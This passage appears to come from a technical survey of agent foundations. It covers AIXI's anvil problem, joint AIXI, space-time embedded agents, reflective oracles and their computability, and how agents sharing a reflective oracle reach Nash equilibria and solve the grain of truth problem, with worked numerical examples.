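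An agent that has to learn about its environment faces a different difficulty, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it is comparing a risky world, which has a 10 per cent chance of ending at each step, with a safe one that produces the same percepts and never ends. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky world by 0.9, so even odds fall below 1 in 100 after 44 steps. Only the agent's death could raise them, and the agent cannot update after it dies. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable world, however dangerous, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows goes to zero. Its estimates for actions it avoids need not change, so an agent that always steps back from a cliff can go on believing that jumping would kill it.

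AIXI could keep a well-founded fear of anvils if it started with one, but it is hard to see how it would acquire one. Bensinger argues that for any program that reproduces AIXI's whole history and then stops, there is always a simpler one that reproduces the history and continues. Xia offers as a counterexample the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, for which a natural prediction is 2 followed by endless zeros. Bensinger replies that a real agent's history looks nothing like this, since all its bad spells so far have ended.

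In their paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter treat the missing probability as unassigned, so it could belong to any continuation of the history. The agent's beliefs are then a set of ordinary probability distributions, one for each way of allocating the missing probability. They value a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, which is called a Choquet integral. AIXI's lowest possible reward is usually 0, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and this rule agrees with interpreting the missing probability as the chance of death.

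The two readings of the missing probability, as death or as ignorance, give different values when the lowest possible reward is not zero. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but action 2 has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, and the agent chooses action 1. If it means ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, because no lower reward exists. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent chooses action 2.

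The ignorance reading also removes the dependence on the scale of rewards. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of −1 at every step, so the agent has no incentive to seek it. Adding a constant to every reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount. The values are also lower semicomputable for a broad class of goals, whereas under the death reading they generally are not when some rewards are negative. However, Wyeth and Hutter do not present the ignorance reading as the correct one. They note that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and that a principled way of distributing the missing probability might be better.

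### One mixture over actions and percepts

If the problem is that actions come from outside every hypothesis, the obvious fix is to have the hypotheses generate actions too. One can write the history as a single string of alternating actions and percepts and apply Solomonoff's mixture to all of it. Wyeth and Hutter call the agent that plans with this mixture joint AIXI. They write that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

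After a history h and an action a_t, joint AIXI gives the next percept the probability

ξ(e_t | h a_t) = ξ(h a_t e_t) / ξ(h a_t)

In ordinary AIXI, a program gains weight by predicting percepts. In joint AIXI, it also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, so the agent's choice becomes evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent takes action R with probability 0.9 and receives a reward of 1 whatever it does. Under the second, it takes R with probability 0.1 and receives 0 whatever it does. The weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9 given R and falls to 0.1 given any other action. Joint AIXI therefore takes R, although the action doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Ordinary AIXI would be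 indifferent, because it considers only what its actions cause.

Joint AIXI's hypotheses still do not include joint AIXI, because its actions come from a maximization that none of its programs can carry out. No general theorem guarantees that it will predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and ask whether the mixture can still learn to predict the percepts.

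They test it in a very simple world, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. By adapting a theorem that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011, they show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the mixture assigns to the correct echo does not converge to 1. The product of these probabilities goes to zero, so joint AIXI's total log loss grows without limit. For ordinary AIXI, the product never falls below the initial weight of the program "echo the action". If that program is 20 bits long, AIXI's total log loss is at most 20 bits.

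Normalising the mixture, by dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by their sum so that they add up to 1, improves the result. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised mixture learns every deterministic world in AIXI's class that keeps returning percepts, whatever the actions. Its probability for the true next percept goes to 1.

Together, the two theorems show that when the original mixture gives the right echo a probability below 1, the shortfall is missing probability. The normalised prediction goes to 1, so the wrong echo's probability must become negligible relative to the right one's. For example, the mixture might give 0.6 to the right echo and 0.0001 to the wrong one, with the rest on no percept at all. Normalising would then turn the 0.6 into more than 0.999. If missing probability means death, the adversary makes the agent keep assigning substantial probability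 to its own death in a world where death never occurs.

Wyeth and Hutter proved the failure only for adversarial actions, which joint AIXI may never choose. A sequence that defeats the mixture has to be uncomputable. The best policy in the echo world is to always send 1, and Solomonoff's mixture easily learns the resulting history of 1s. This does not prove that joint AIXI would find that policy, and Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They also leave open whether normalising helps in worlds that involve chance, though they think it unlikely.

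These difficulties make Hutter's original design look less arbitrary. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) compares similar options for a program that sees a series of examples and predicts a label for each. A mixture that takes the examples as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels does slightly better than one that predicts both. AIXI's mixture has the same form as the labels-only mixture, with actions in place of examples.

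Wyeth and Hutter also mention a compromise that turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before mixing, so that programs gain weight only for predicting percepts. The new mixture gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so the new mixture can learn the echo world too. Other repairs change more of the design. Reflective oracles bring the agent and its hypotheses to the same level of computability, and an agent called Self-AIXI keeps separate beliefs about its environment and its own policy.

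### An agent that the world computes

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) removed the boundary between the agent and its environment in two stages. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can read and rewrite both, but kept an unlimited computer outside the world to run the code. They then dropped the outside computer and let the environment run the agent as well, so the agent became a pattern of bits that changes according to the laws of its world.

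Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and π_t the contents of its part of the world at step t. The value of a history is

V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) · [γ_t · u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)]

Here ρ is the best available estimate of how the world behaves, u scores histories and γ_t is the discount. The best agent is the initial program of at most l bits with the highest value. Without the length limit, the best program might be infinitely long.

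AIXI's formula alternates between sums over percepts and maxima over actions. Orseau and Ring's formula has a single maximum at the start, when somebody picks π₁, and only sums after that. Orseau and Ring accept that this implies only the programmers genuinely choose anything, and add that the programmers are part of the world too.

They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and it scores 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may fly in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. The agent may need to detect and dodge gliders, and it may drift away from its original cells until no clear line separates it from its surroundings.

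This framework answers all three complaints, because the world can alter or destroy the agent, the agent needs no more computing power than the world provides, and its actions are physical events. But universal guarantees become harder to get. Orseau and Ring observe that an environment that can read the agent's code can always give one particular program a reward of 0 and every other program a reward of 1. So no program can match all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

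Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the most extreme version is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. It ranks finished programs by how well they perform but doesn't explain how a good one would reason. Almost everything depends on ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it. They consider it a strength that the definition never has to deal with self-reference, since the best program will handle it as well as its world requires. But this leaves the problem to whoever writes the program. In a working paper that MIRI announced in 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares agree that the framework fits the real world better than the traditional one. They then consider a self-modifying agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In their formal-logic model, an agent with one naive design can reason its way into putting off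 an important task for ever.

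## How can an oracle answer questions about programs that consult it?

A reflective oracle answers questions about every program that can query it, including a reasoner and the world it reasons about. It avoids the contradiction in the diagonal argument by answering at random when any fixed answer would be wrong.

### The definition

A query consists of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and it asks whether M returns 1 with probability above p. M may flip coins and may itself query the oracle O. Suppose for now that M always halts and returns 0 or 1. Fallenstein and colleagues call O reflective if it meets two conditions for every such query:

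- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1 with certainty.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies. O may then answer 0, answer 1, or flip a coin with any bias.

Each call uses fresh randomness, so a program that submits the same query twice may get different answers. A table that lists the probability of a 1 for every query therefore describes the oracle completely. M may consult O while it runs, so its behaviour may depend on this table. The two conditions therefore test whether a finished table is consistent, but they give no procedure for filling one in.

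### Programs that contradict the oracle

The simplest difficult case is the liar machine, which queries O about whether the machine itself will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns the opposite of O's answer. It can refer to itself because a standard construction in computability theory gives a program access to its own source code. Let x be the probability that O answers 1, so that the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were above 1/2, the machine would return 1 less than half the time, so O would have to answer 0 with certainty, making x = 0, a contradiction. If x were below 1/2, O would have to answer 1 with certainty, which is also a contradiction. Only x = 1/2 is consistent, so O must answer 0 or 1 with equal probability.

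The coin need not be fair for other programs. Suppose that M contradicts the oracle's answer about the threshold 1/2 with probability 0.8, and otherwise returns 1. It then returns 1 with probability

0.8 · (1 − x) + 0.2 = 1 − 0.8x

If O always answered 1, M would return 1 with probability 0.2, so the answer would be wrong. If O always answered 0, M would return 1 with probability 1, so the answer would again be wrong. O can randomise only if M returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2. If x is the probability that O answers 1, this requires 1 − 0.8x = 0.5, so O must answer 1 with probability 0.625.

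A program that contradicts the oracle less than half the time causes no difficulty. If the figure is 0.4 instead of 0.8, M returns 1 with probability at least 0.6 whatever the oracle does, so O answers 1.

A program might try to avoid the randomness by using binary search to estimate its own probability of returning 1. It asks the oracle about the threshold 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to less than 0.001. Suppose a program D does this and returns 0 if the final range lies above 1/2 and 1 if it lies below. If D's probability of returning 1 were above 1/2, the search would always end above 1/2 and D would always return 0, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, and the oracle's first answer is a fair coin flip. The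 later answers bring the estimate close to 1/2, on the side given by the first answer.

D's estimate is accurate to 0.001, but D still cannot falsify that estimate. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the randomness at equality prevents a program from determining such a probability exactly, which a diagonal argument would require.

### Why such an oracle exists

Each of these examples involves one query, but a reflective oracle has to pass the test for infinitely many queries at once, and the programs in those queries may consult the oracle about one another.

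A graph shows why a single query always has a solution. For the program that contradicts the oracle with probability 0.8, the horizontal axis shows x and the vertical axis shows the permitted values of the oracle's answer probability. The only permitted value is 1 when x is below 0.625 and 0 when x is above it. At 0.625 every value from 0 to 1 is permitted, so a vertical segment connects the two levels. The graph must therefore cross the diagonal, where the permitted value equals x, and it does so at 0.625. If the oracle had to give a fixed answer at equality, the vertical segment would be missing and the graph would jump from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it.

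Fallenstein and colleagues' general proof does the same for all queries together. Besides the table of the oracle's answers, it uses a second table that gives each program a number, which stands for its probability of returning 1. The proof treats a program together with its current memory as a program in its own right, so each step of computation turns one program into another. The rules for the second table are then simple:

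- If a program takes an ordinary step, its number equals the number of the program it turns into.
- If it flips a coin, its number is the average of the numbers for the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- If it queries the oracle, its number is again a weighted average, with weights from the table of answers.
- If it halts, its number is its output.

The table of answers must satisfy the two reflection conditions, applied to the numbers in the second table. A pair of tables that satisfies all the rules describes a reflective oracle.

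Such a pair exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in Ky Fan's extension to infinitely many dimensions. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns a set of permitted points to each point of a suitable space. Suppose each set is non-empty, closed and convex (it contains every point between any two of its members). Suppose also that whenever a sequence of points and a sequence of their permitted points both converge, the second limit is permitted for the first. Then some point belongs to its own set. Here a point is a pair of tables. The freedom to randomise is essential because the interval from 0 to 1 is convex, but the set containing only 0 and 1 is not.

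### Finding answers by solving a game

The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof that does give one for some finite sets of queries. The programs in such a set may query the oracle only about members of the set, and there must be a fixed limit on how many calls each program makes. The proof turns the set into a game and relies on the existence of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

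For the program that contradicts the oracle with probability 0.8, the game has three players, who each choose 0 or 1. The main player's choice represents the oracle's answer. Choosing 0 gives a payoff of 0.5, the threshold in the query. Choosing 1 should give a payoff equal to the probability that the program returns 1. But that probability depends on how often the oracle answers 1, and in an ordinary game a player's payoff can't depend on how often they make each choice.

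A second player, the copy, therefore supplies a sample answer. The main player's payoff for choosing 1 is 1 if the copy chooses 0, and 0.2 if the copy chooses 1.

A third player makes the copy choose 1 exactly as often as the main player does. The copy scores by matching the third player's choice. The third player scores when the copy and the main player choose differently and it matches the main player. If the copy chose 1 more often than the main player, the main player's choice would usually be 0 when the two differed, so the third player would do best to choose 0 every time. The copy would then do best to choose 0 every time too, which contradicts the assumption that it chose 1 more often. Assuming that the copy chose 1 less often leads to the same kind of contradiction.

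In equilibrium the main player earns 0.5 from choosing 0 and 1 − 0.8x from choosing 1. The two payoffs are equal at x = 0.625, the same answer as before.

A set of n queries needs n(2B + 1) players, because each call needs its own independent sample. For example, ten queries about programs that each make up to three calls (B = 3) need 70 players in total. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria will then find consistent answers to all the queries. Conversely, agents that choose their actions by querying a reflective oracle play Nash equilibria against one another.

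### Programs that never halt

Universal prediction has to consider every program, including those that never halt, so the oracle must answer questions about them too. According to jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, the first version required the oracle to answer 0 about any program that might fail to halt under some oracle. This rule would let one find out whether an ordinary program halts, by asking the oracle about a second program that runs the first and then returns 1. Fallenstein dropped the rule in *Multibit reflective oracles*, which made it much simpler to define the kind of prior that AIXI uses.

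The later definition keeps the first condition but changes the second, so that O must answer 0 if M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. For programs that always halt, this is equivalent to the original condition.

In the earlier example, a program prints 1 with probability 1/2, prints 0 with probability 1/4 and gets stuck with probability 1/4. The oracle must answer 1 for every threshold below 1/2 and 0 for every threshold above 3/4. Between those values, the conditions don't restrict its answers. In the strict form of the definition, which Wyeth and colleagues use, the answers switch from 1 to 0 at a single point q, which can lie anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4. If q is 0.6, a program that consults the oracle can treat this one as printing 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The oracle has in effect divided the 0.25 probability of getting stuck, adding 0.1 to the probability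 of 1 and 0.15 to the probability of 0.

This is called completion. It turns a semimeasure into a full probability measure, and binary search recovers the completed probabilities to any precision. The search cannot get stuck itself, because it only submits the stuck program's description to the oracle and never runs the program.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses a looser definition that lets the oracle randomise at every threshold in the gap. Binary search can then end at a different point each time, and the completed probability is the average of these points. If the oracle flips fair coins throughout the gap in the example, the average is in the middle of the gap, and each symbol gets half of the missing probability.

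Completion never lowers the probability that a program gives to a string. Completing a mixture of all oracle-using programs therefore produces a measure that is in the class and still gives every member its share of weight. Kusum's predictor and the reflective universal inductor of Meulemans and colleagues depend on this property.

The existence proof shows that the choice of q is arbitrary. When a program loops, it eventually returns to an earlier state. The rule for ordinary steps then requires only that the program's number equal itself, which is true of any number.

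This freedom also explains why a reflective oracle generally can't determine whether a program halts. A program might run some computation and return 1 if the computation finishes. The oracle must answer 1 if the computation finishes, but it may answer 0 or 1 if the computation never does, so an answer of 1 doesn't show whether the computation finishes.

### An oracle that a program can approximate

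The fixed-point proof left open how uncomputable a reflective oracle has to be. Wyeth and colleagues recall that completed probabilities looked as though they might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy altogether, above every level of the computability ladder. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* showed that one such oracle is limit-computable, by giving a program that builds it in stages:

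1. List all possible queries in a fixed order.
2. At stage k, consider tables that cover only the first k queries and contain only multiples of 2^(−k). There are finitely many.
3. Test a table by running each program in those queries for k steps, with the table in place of the oracle. Add up the probabilities of the outputs seen so far. The table fails if these totals already violate one of the reflection conditions.
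4. If a table passes, look for a finer table at stage k + 1 that changes each old entry by at most 2^(−k−1) and also passes. If there is none, go back and try another table.

The test has to allow for rounding. When a program calls the oracle at stage k, it gets a 1 with slightly less than the listed probability p and a 0 with slightly less than probability 1 − p. In the remaining cases, the run stops without output. The totals are therefore underestimates, so a rounded copy of a true reflective oracle never fails the test.

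Suppose the query about the program with the 0.8 rule is among the first three and the program finishes within three steps. At stage 3 the possible entries are multiples of 1/8, with a rounding allowance of 1/16 on each side. With an entry of 1/2, the program returns 1 with a total probability of at least 0.55, so the entry should have been 1. With 3/4, it returns 0 with a total probability of at least 0.55, so the entry should have been 0. With 5/8, or 0.625, both totals are 0.45 and neither condition is violated. All the other entries fail.

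The search never runs out of tables to try, because rounded copies of a true reflective oracle pass at every stage. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search can return to it only finitely often. Every entry therefore converges, and the limit is a reflective oracle. The algorithm is explicit, but the proof that it succeeds relies on the fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a reflective oracle exists.

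Limit-computability doesn't make the oracle practical. No program can determine in general when the search has backtracked for the last time. The search is also enormous, with about 10^30 possible tables at stage 10, where the tables cover only ten queries.

The result does show that reflective oracles are not, in general, as powerful as a halting oracle, because no single program can use every reflective oracle to decide whether ordinary programs halt. If one could, it would work with the limit-computable oracle. A halting oracle is enough to calculate any limit-computable quantity, so a program with this ability could calculate the probability that this oracle answers 1 to a query about the program itself, without making the query. It could then do the opposite of the more likely answer. Such a program behaves the same way every time, so the oracle's answer about it must be a definite 0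 or 1, and the program contradicts it. A similar argument shows that no reflective oracle is computable.

### Larger alphabets

The original definition covers programs that return 0 or 1. One can encode an action or a percept as a string of bits and ask about one bit at a time. Wyeth and colleagues instead extend the oracle to any finite alphabet. A query then also includes a symbol, and the question is whether the program prints that symbol with probability above p.

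The new difficulty is keeping the answers about different symbols consistent. Suppose a program prints a with probability 0.3, prints b with probability 0.3 and otherwise gets stuck, and the alphabet also contains c. If the oracle could add the missing 0.4 to each symbol separately, it might assign 0.7 to a, 0.7 to b and 0.4 to c, which adds up to 1.8. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require each symbol's switching point to be at least the probability that the program prints it, and all the switching points to sum to 1. Here, 0.4 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.2 for c would meet both requirements.

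The existence proof still works if the second table holds a probability distribution for each program instead of a single number. The staged construction needs further checks at each stage to ensure that the switching points sum to 1 in the limit. This gives a limit-computable oracle for every finite alphabet, and because it uses the strict definition, binary search always converges to the same point.

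Wyeth and colleagues also let symbols have types, such as actions and percepts. For a query about an action, the oracle completes a program into a distribution over actions and treats any output of the wrong type like a failure to halt. The same oracle can then be used for both an agent's policy and its environment.

### Many oracles, none of them canonical

More than one oracle can satisfy the reflection conditions. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above 1/2, and then returns the oracle's answer. The oracle is right if it always answers 1, always answers 0, or picks between them with equal probability. For ten different programs of this kind, the oracle's answers can be chosen independently, which gives 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Each combination extends to a complete reflective oracle, because consistent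 answers about a group of programs that query the oracle only about one another can always be extended to all other queries.

Self-fulfilling forecasts have the same structure. If depositors withdraw their money whenever an oracle predicts that their bank will fail, and otherwise leave it there, either prediction may come true. The definition of a reflective oracle guarantees that it is accurate given its own answers, but doesn't favour the prediction with the better outcome or the one that is easier to calculate.

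The choice of oracle also affects how much a program can compute with its help. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any probability measure, some reflective oracle makes it computable. They take a program that never halts on any input. The oracle may complete this program's output in any way, so its answers about the program can encode any measure. For instance, they could encode which ordinary programs halt, and a program that consulted this oracle could then decide whether any ordinary program halts. Because the encoded measure can be arbitrary, some reflective oracles are far from limit-computable. The definition does not require limit-computability, so getting its benefits depends on choosing an oracle that has it.

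Every measure that is computable without an oracle is available whichever reflective oracle is chosen. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other measure is available with every reflective oracle, and whether reflective oracles are in some sense the unique or central solution to the problem of mutual prediction.

A reflective oracle's guarantees cover only programs that consult that same oracle. If two reasoners used different oracles, neither oracle would be guaranteed to be right about the reasoner using the other. Nobody has proposed a canonical reflective oracle that all reasoners would have reason to adopt. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for separate players. They find it more sensible for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment.

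## Do agents that share a reflective oracle learn to predict one another?

Agents that know the program for their world can use a reflective oracle to choose their best actions, and together their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Agents that do not know one another's strategies must learn them from experience, which works only if each agent's hypotheses include the strategies the others use.

### Choosing an action with one query

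Suppose an agent must choose action 0 or 1 and has a program that simulates its world and scores the outcome from 0 to 1. It could run the program many times with each action and compare the average scores. But if the world contains other agents that use the same method, the agents would all simulate one another forever.

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this by turning the comparison into a probability. They define a program E that simulates the world once with each action and returns 1 with probability

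(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

where u₁ and u₀ are the scores for actions 1 and 0. Averaged over chance events in the world, this is above 1/2 if action 1 is better and below 1/2 if action 0 is better. The agent never runs E. It asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and the oracle's answer is its action. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm.

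For example, suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, with scores of 1 and 0.75. E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent gets $20. An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on.

This is a form of causal decision theory, which recommends the action whose causal effects are best. E varies the agent's own action and leaves everything else in the world unchanged, including any copies of the agent. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 0.75 each if both cooperate and 0.25 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns 0.25 more whatever the other player does. If action 1 is to defect, E returns 1 with probability 0.625, so the oracle must answer 1 and two identical agents both defect.

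### Why these agents play a Nash equilibrium

When a world contains several such agents, each has its own version of E, which varies that agent's action while the others choose as usual. E simulates the other agents, but each of them makes one oracle call and stops, so the simulation does not loop.

In an uneven version of Matching Pennies, player 1 gets 1 if both coins show heads, 0.5 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 gets 1 if the coins differ and nothing if they match. Player 1 shows heads with probability x, and player 2 shows heads with probability y. For both players, action 1 is heads.

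Player 1 expects y from heads and 0.5(1 − y) from tails, so E₁ returns 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.75y. Player 2 expects 1 − x from heads and x from tails, so E₂ returns 1 with probability 1 − x. The oracle's answers have to be consistent with both:

- If y were above 1/3, E₁ would return 1 more than half the time, and the oracle would make player 1 always show heads. E₂ would then never return 1, so player 2 would always show tails. That makes y = 0, a contradiction.
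- If y were below 1/3, player 1 would always show tails and player 2 would always show heads. That makes y = 1, another contradiction.
- So y = 1/3. The oracle can randomise player 2's action only if E₂ returns 1 exactly half the time, which requires x = 1/2.

The oracle must therefore make player 1 show heads with probability 1/2 and player 2 with probability 1/3. These are the game's only equilibrium strategies. Player 1's larger prize for matching heads makes player 2 show heads less often but does not change how often player 1 shows heads.

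Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the oracle's answers to these queries meet the reflection conditions exactly when the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. They offer this as a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds, whereas game theory normally starts from a list of players and treats them as special.

Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of such a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. Suppose two drivers meet on a road and each scores 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't. One oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes each flip a coin, so they crash half the time. The drivers reason the same way in all three cases, and only the oracle differs.

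### Reflective AIXI

The agents so far know the program for their world. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein and colleagues describe agents that have to learn it. They first build a predictor whose hypotheses are programs that may query the oracle, with the oracle completing any that might get stuck. To predict the next bit, the predictor:

1. draws a program at random, with simpler programs more likely;
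2. accepts it with the probability that it would have produced the bits seen so far, and otherwise draws again;
3. runs the accepted program to get the next bit.

This has the same effect as Bayes' rule. After five 1s, for example, the predictor accepts every draw of "always 1" but, on average, only one in 32 draws of "fair coin".

The predictor is a program that queries the oracle, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain it. One of these worlds outputs whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability, a rule that would make any computable predictor fail. The reflective predictor converges to a probability of 1/2 for each bit, which is correct because the oracle makes that world's output random.

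Reflective AIXI uses the same kind of hypotheses for environments. It calculates the value of each action as AIXI does, and queries the oracle to choose between them. If two reflective AIXIs share an oracle, each one's hypotheses include the world containing the other. This answers the objection that AIXI cannot consider a world containing another AIXI.

Ties between actions of equal value make exact AIXI harder to compute. The oracle also handles these ties, because it can pick either action. An exactly optimal policy is therefore limit-computable if the oracle is. Partly for this reason, Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency.

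Reflective AIXI still has the anvil problem, because its formula makes the same assumption about the agent's later choices as AIXI's does. Completion also removes the missing probability that one could read as a chance of death, so a hypothesis has to represent death in some other way, such as a state with no further reward.

Wyeth and Hutter see the assumption that agents have unlimited computation as the serious remaining limitation, and say it is unclear how such agents would treat improvements to themselves. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that reflective oracles do not exist in the real world. Real systems that predict one another will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts.

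### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked when players who learn from experience reach a Nash equilibrium in a game they repeat forever. Each player has beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and chooses the best response. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches an equilibrium if each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

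Finding a suitable class of strategies is difficult because the other agents are choosing best responses too, so the class must contain the best responses to beliefs about the strategies in it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Against an opponent who will defect from step 10, a patient player does best to cooperate before step 9 and defect from then on, and this strategy is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, some best responses fall outside the class.

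Large classes of strategies usually don't contain the best responses to themselves, for the same reason that AIXI cannot model another AIXI. The best response to a class of programs tends to need more computing power than any program in the class. The class of all possible strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member positive weight.

### Building a class that contains its own best responses

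Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem with one reflective oracle that all the players use.

We can list every program that may query the oracle and use the oracle to complete each one, so that every item on the list is a full strategy. The list contains every strategy that an oracle-using program can carry out, including all computable strategies, because completion doesn't change a program that never gets stuck.

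**The goal is a mixture that is itself on the list.** A player who doesn't know an opponent's strategy can expect a weighted average of all the strategies on the list. But with Solomonoff-style weights, which sum to less than 1, it isn't clear that a program can calculate this average's predictions, because each prediction is a ratio whose denominator a program can approach only from below.

Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a program Q that refers to itself. Let π(h) be the probability that strategy π makes the moves in history h, let w_π be its weight, and let ζ be the oracle's completion of Q. After history h, Q prints move a with probability

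Σ_π w_π · π(h) · π(a | h) / ζ(h)

The denominator is now Q's own completed probability for the history so far. Q finds it by querying the oracle about itself instead of running itself, which avoids an infinite regress. Multiplying by ζ(h) cancels the denominator, and completion never lowers a probability, so ζ gives every history at least as much probability as the weighted sum does. A player who expects ζ can therefore learn any strategy on the list.

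Suppose there are only two strategies, "always heads" with weight 0.5 and "fair coin" with weight 0.25. On the first move, Q prints heads with probability 0.625 and tails with probability 0.125, and otherwise gets stuck. Suppose the oracle completes these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. After one head, Q prints heads again with probability 0.5625/0.7, or about 0.80. The probability of two heads under ζ is therefore at least 0.5625, which is the weighted sum 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25.

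**Best responses are on the list.** A player combines the rules of the game with ζ for each opponent. With the oracle's help, a program can calculate the expected value of each move to any precision, because discounting limits how much the distant future matters. Approximate values cannot settle a tie, so the program compares moves with the same kind of query as before. The best response is therefore a program that queries the oracle, so it is on the list.

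Each player's beliefs now contain a grain of truth. The players can have different priors, because *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that the corresponding result for environments holds for every lower semicomputable prior.

### When the players know the game

Wyeth and colleagues then apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Suppose the players repeat a computable game forever, and each knows its own payoffs, sees the others' moves and plays a best response to ζ. Then for any ε above zero, with probability 1, their play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium from some time on. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

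Early play can differ considerably from equilibrium play. A Bayesian player whose opponent at rock, paper, scissors has usually chosen rock will choose paper, although in equilibrium both players choose each move with equal probability. Bayesian players never need to randomise, since some single move is always at least as good as any other. They can still play a random equilibrium, because the oracle may randomise when two moves have exactly equal value.

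The equilibrium is for the whole repeated game, but it is close to a single-round equilibrium if the players care almost only about the current round. Such players would show heads about half the time in ordinary Matching Pennies, and with probabilities of about 1/2 and 1/3 in the uneven version. Patient players have more possible outcomes. In the small class for the prisoner's dilemma, they may cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever, depending on their initial beliefs.

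This theorem fills a gap in the 2016 paper, which stated that convergence followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's result but did not construct the class of strategies or give a proof. The 2016 paper also said that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues show that the players need not know this, though they must all still be Bayesian.

### When the players do not know the game

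A grain of truth is not enough if the players must also learn the rules. The 2016 paper describes two Bayesian agents that play Matching Pennies without knowing the game or that another player exists. Player 1, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two rounds in three but could win every round by always showing heads. Player 2 could win every round by showing the opposite of player 1's pattern. Neither tries anything else, because each has a dogmatic prior that any change will probably bring zero reward forever.

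If player 2 knew the rules, it would not settle for winning one round in three. Whatever it believed about player 1's next coin, it would expect one of heads or tails to give it at least an even chance of winning the round.

Without that knowledge, the players need to explore more. Wyeth and colleagues have the players use Thompson sampling over all environments that oracle-using programs can generate. These environments include any computable game together with the other players, so players don't have to know at the start that other players exist. The game also doesn't have to consist of repeated rounds. For every ε above zero, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of its best response tends to 1. With a suitable oracle, all these strategies are limit-computable.

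This guarantee is weaker than a Nash equilibrium among players who know the game and one another's strategies. Those players can choose best responses in every situation, including ones that never arise, whereas learners become reliable only in the situations they meet. The guarantee also doesn't rule out a player falling into a permanent trap while exploring, as a single Thompson sampler can.

Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior's weights to sum to 1 and to be calculable by a program to any precision, which rules out Solomonoff's weights. The weights must sum to 1 because Thompson sampling draws a single environment, and it would sometimes draw nothing if they summed to less.

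### Why the impossibility results do not apply

Several earlier results suggested that no large class could have a grain of truth. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in many repeated games, a class of strategies cannot meet all of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict one another.
- The class stays closed under simple changes, such as renaming the moves.
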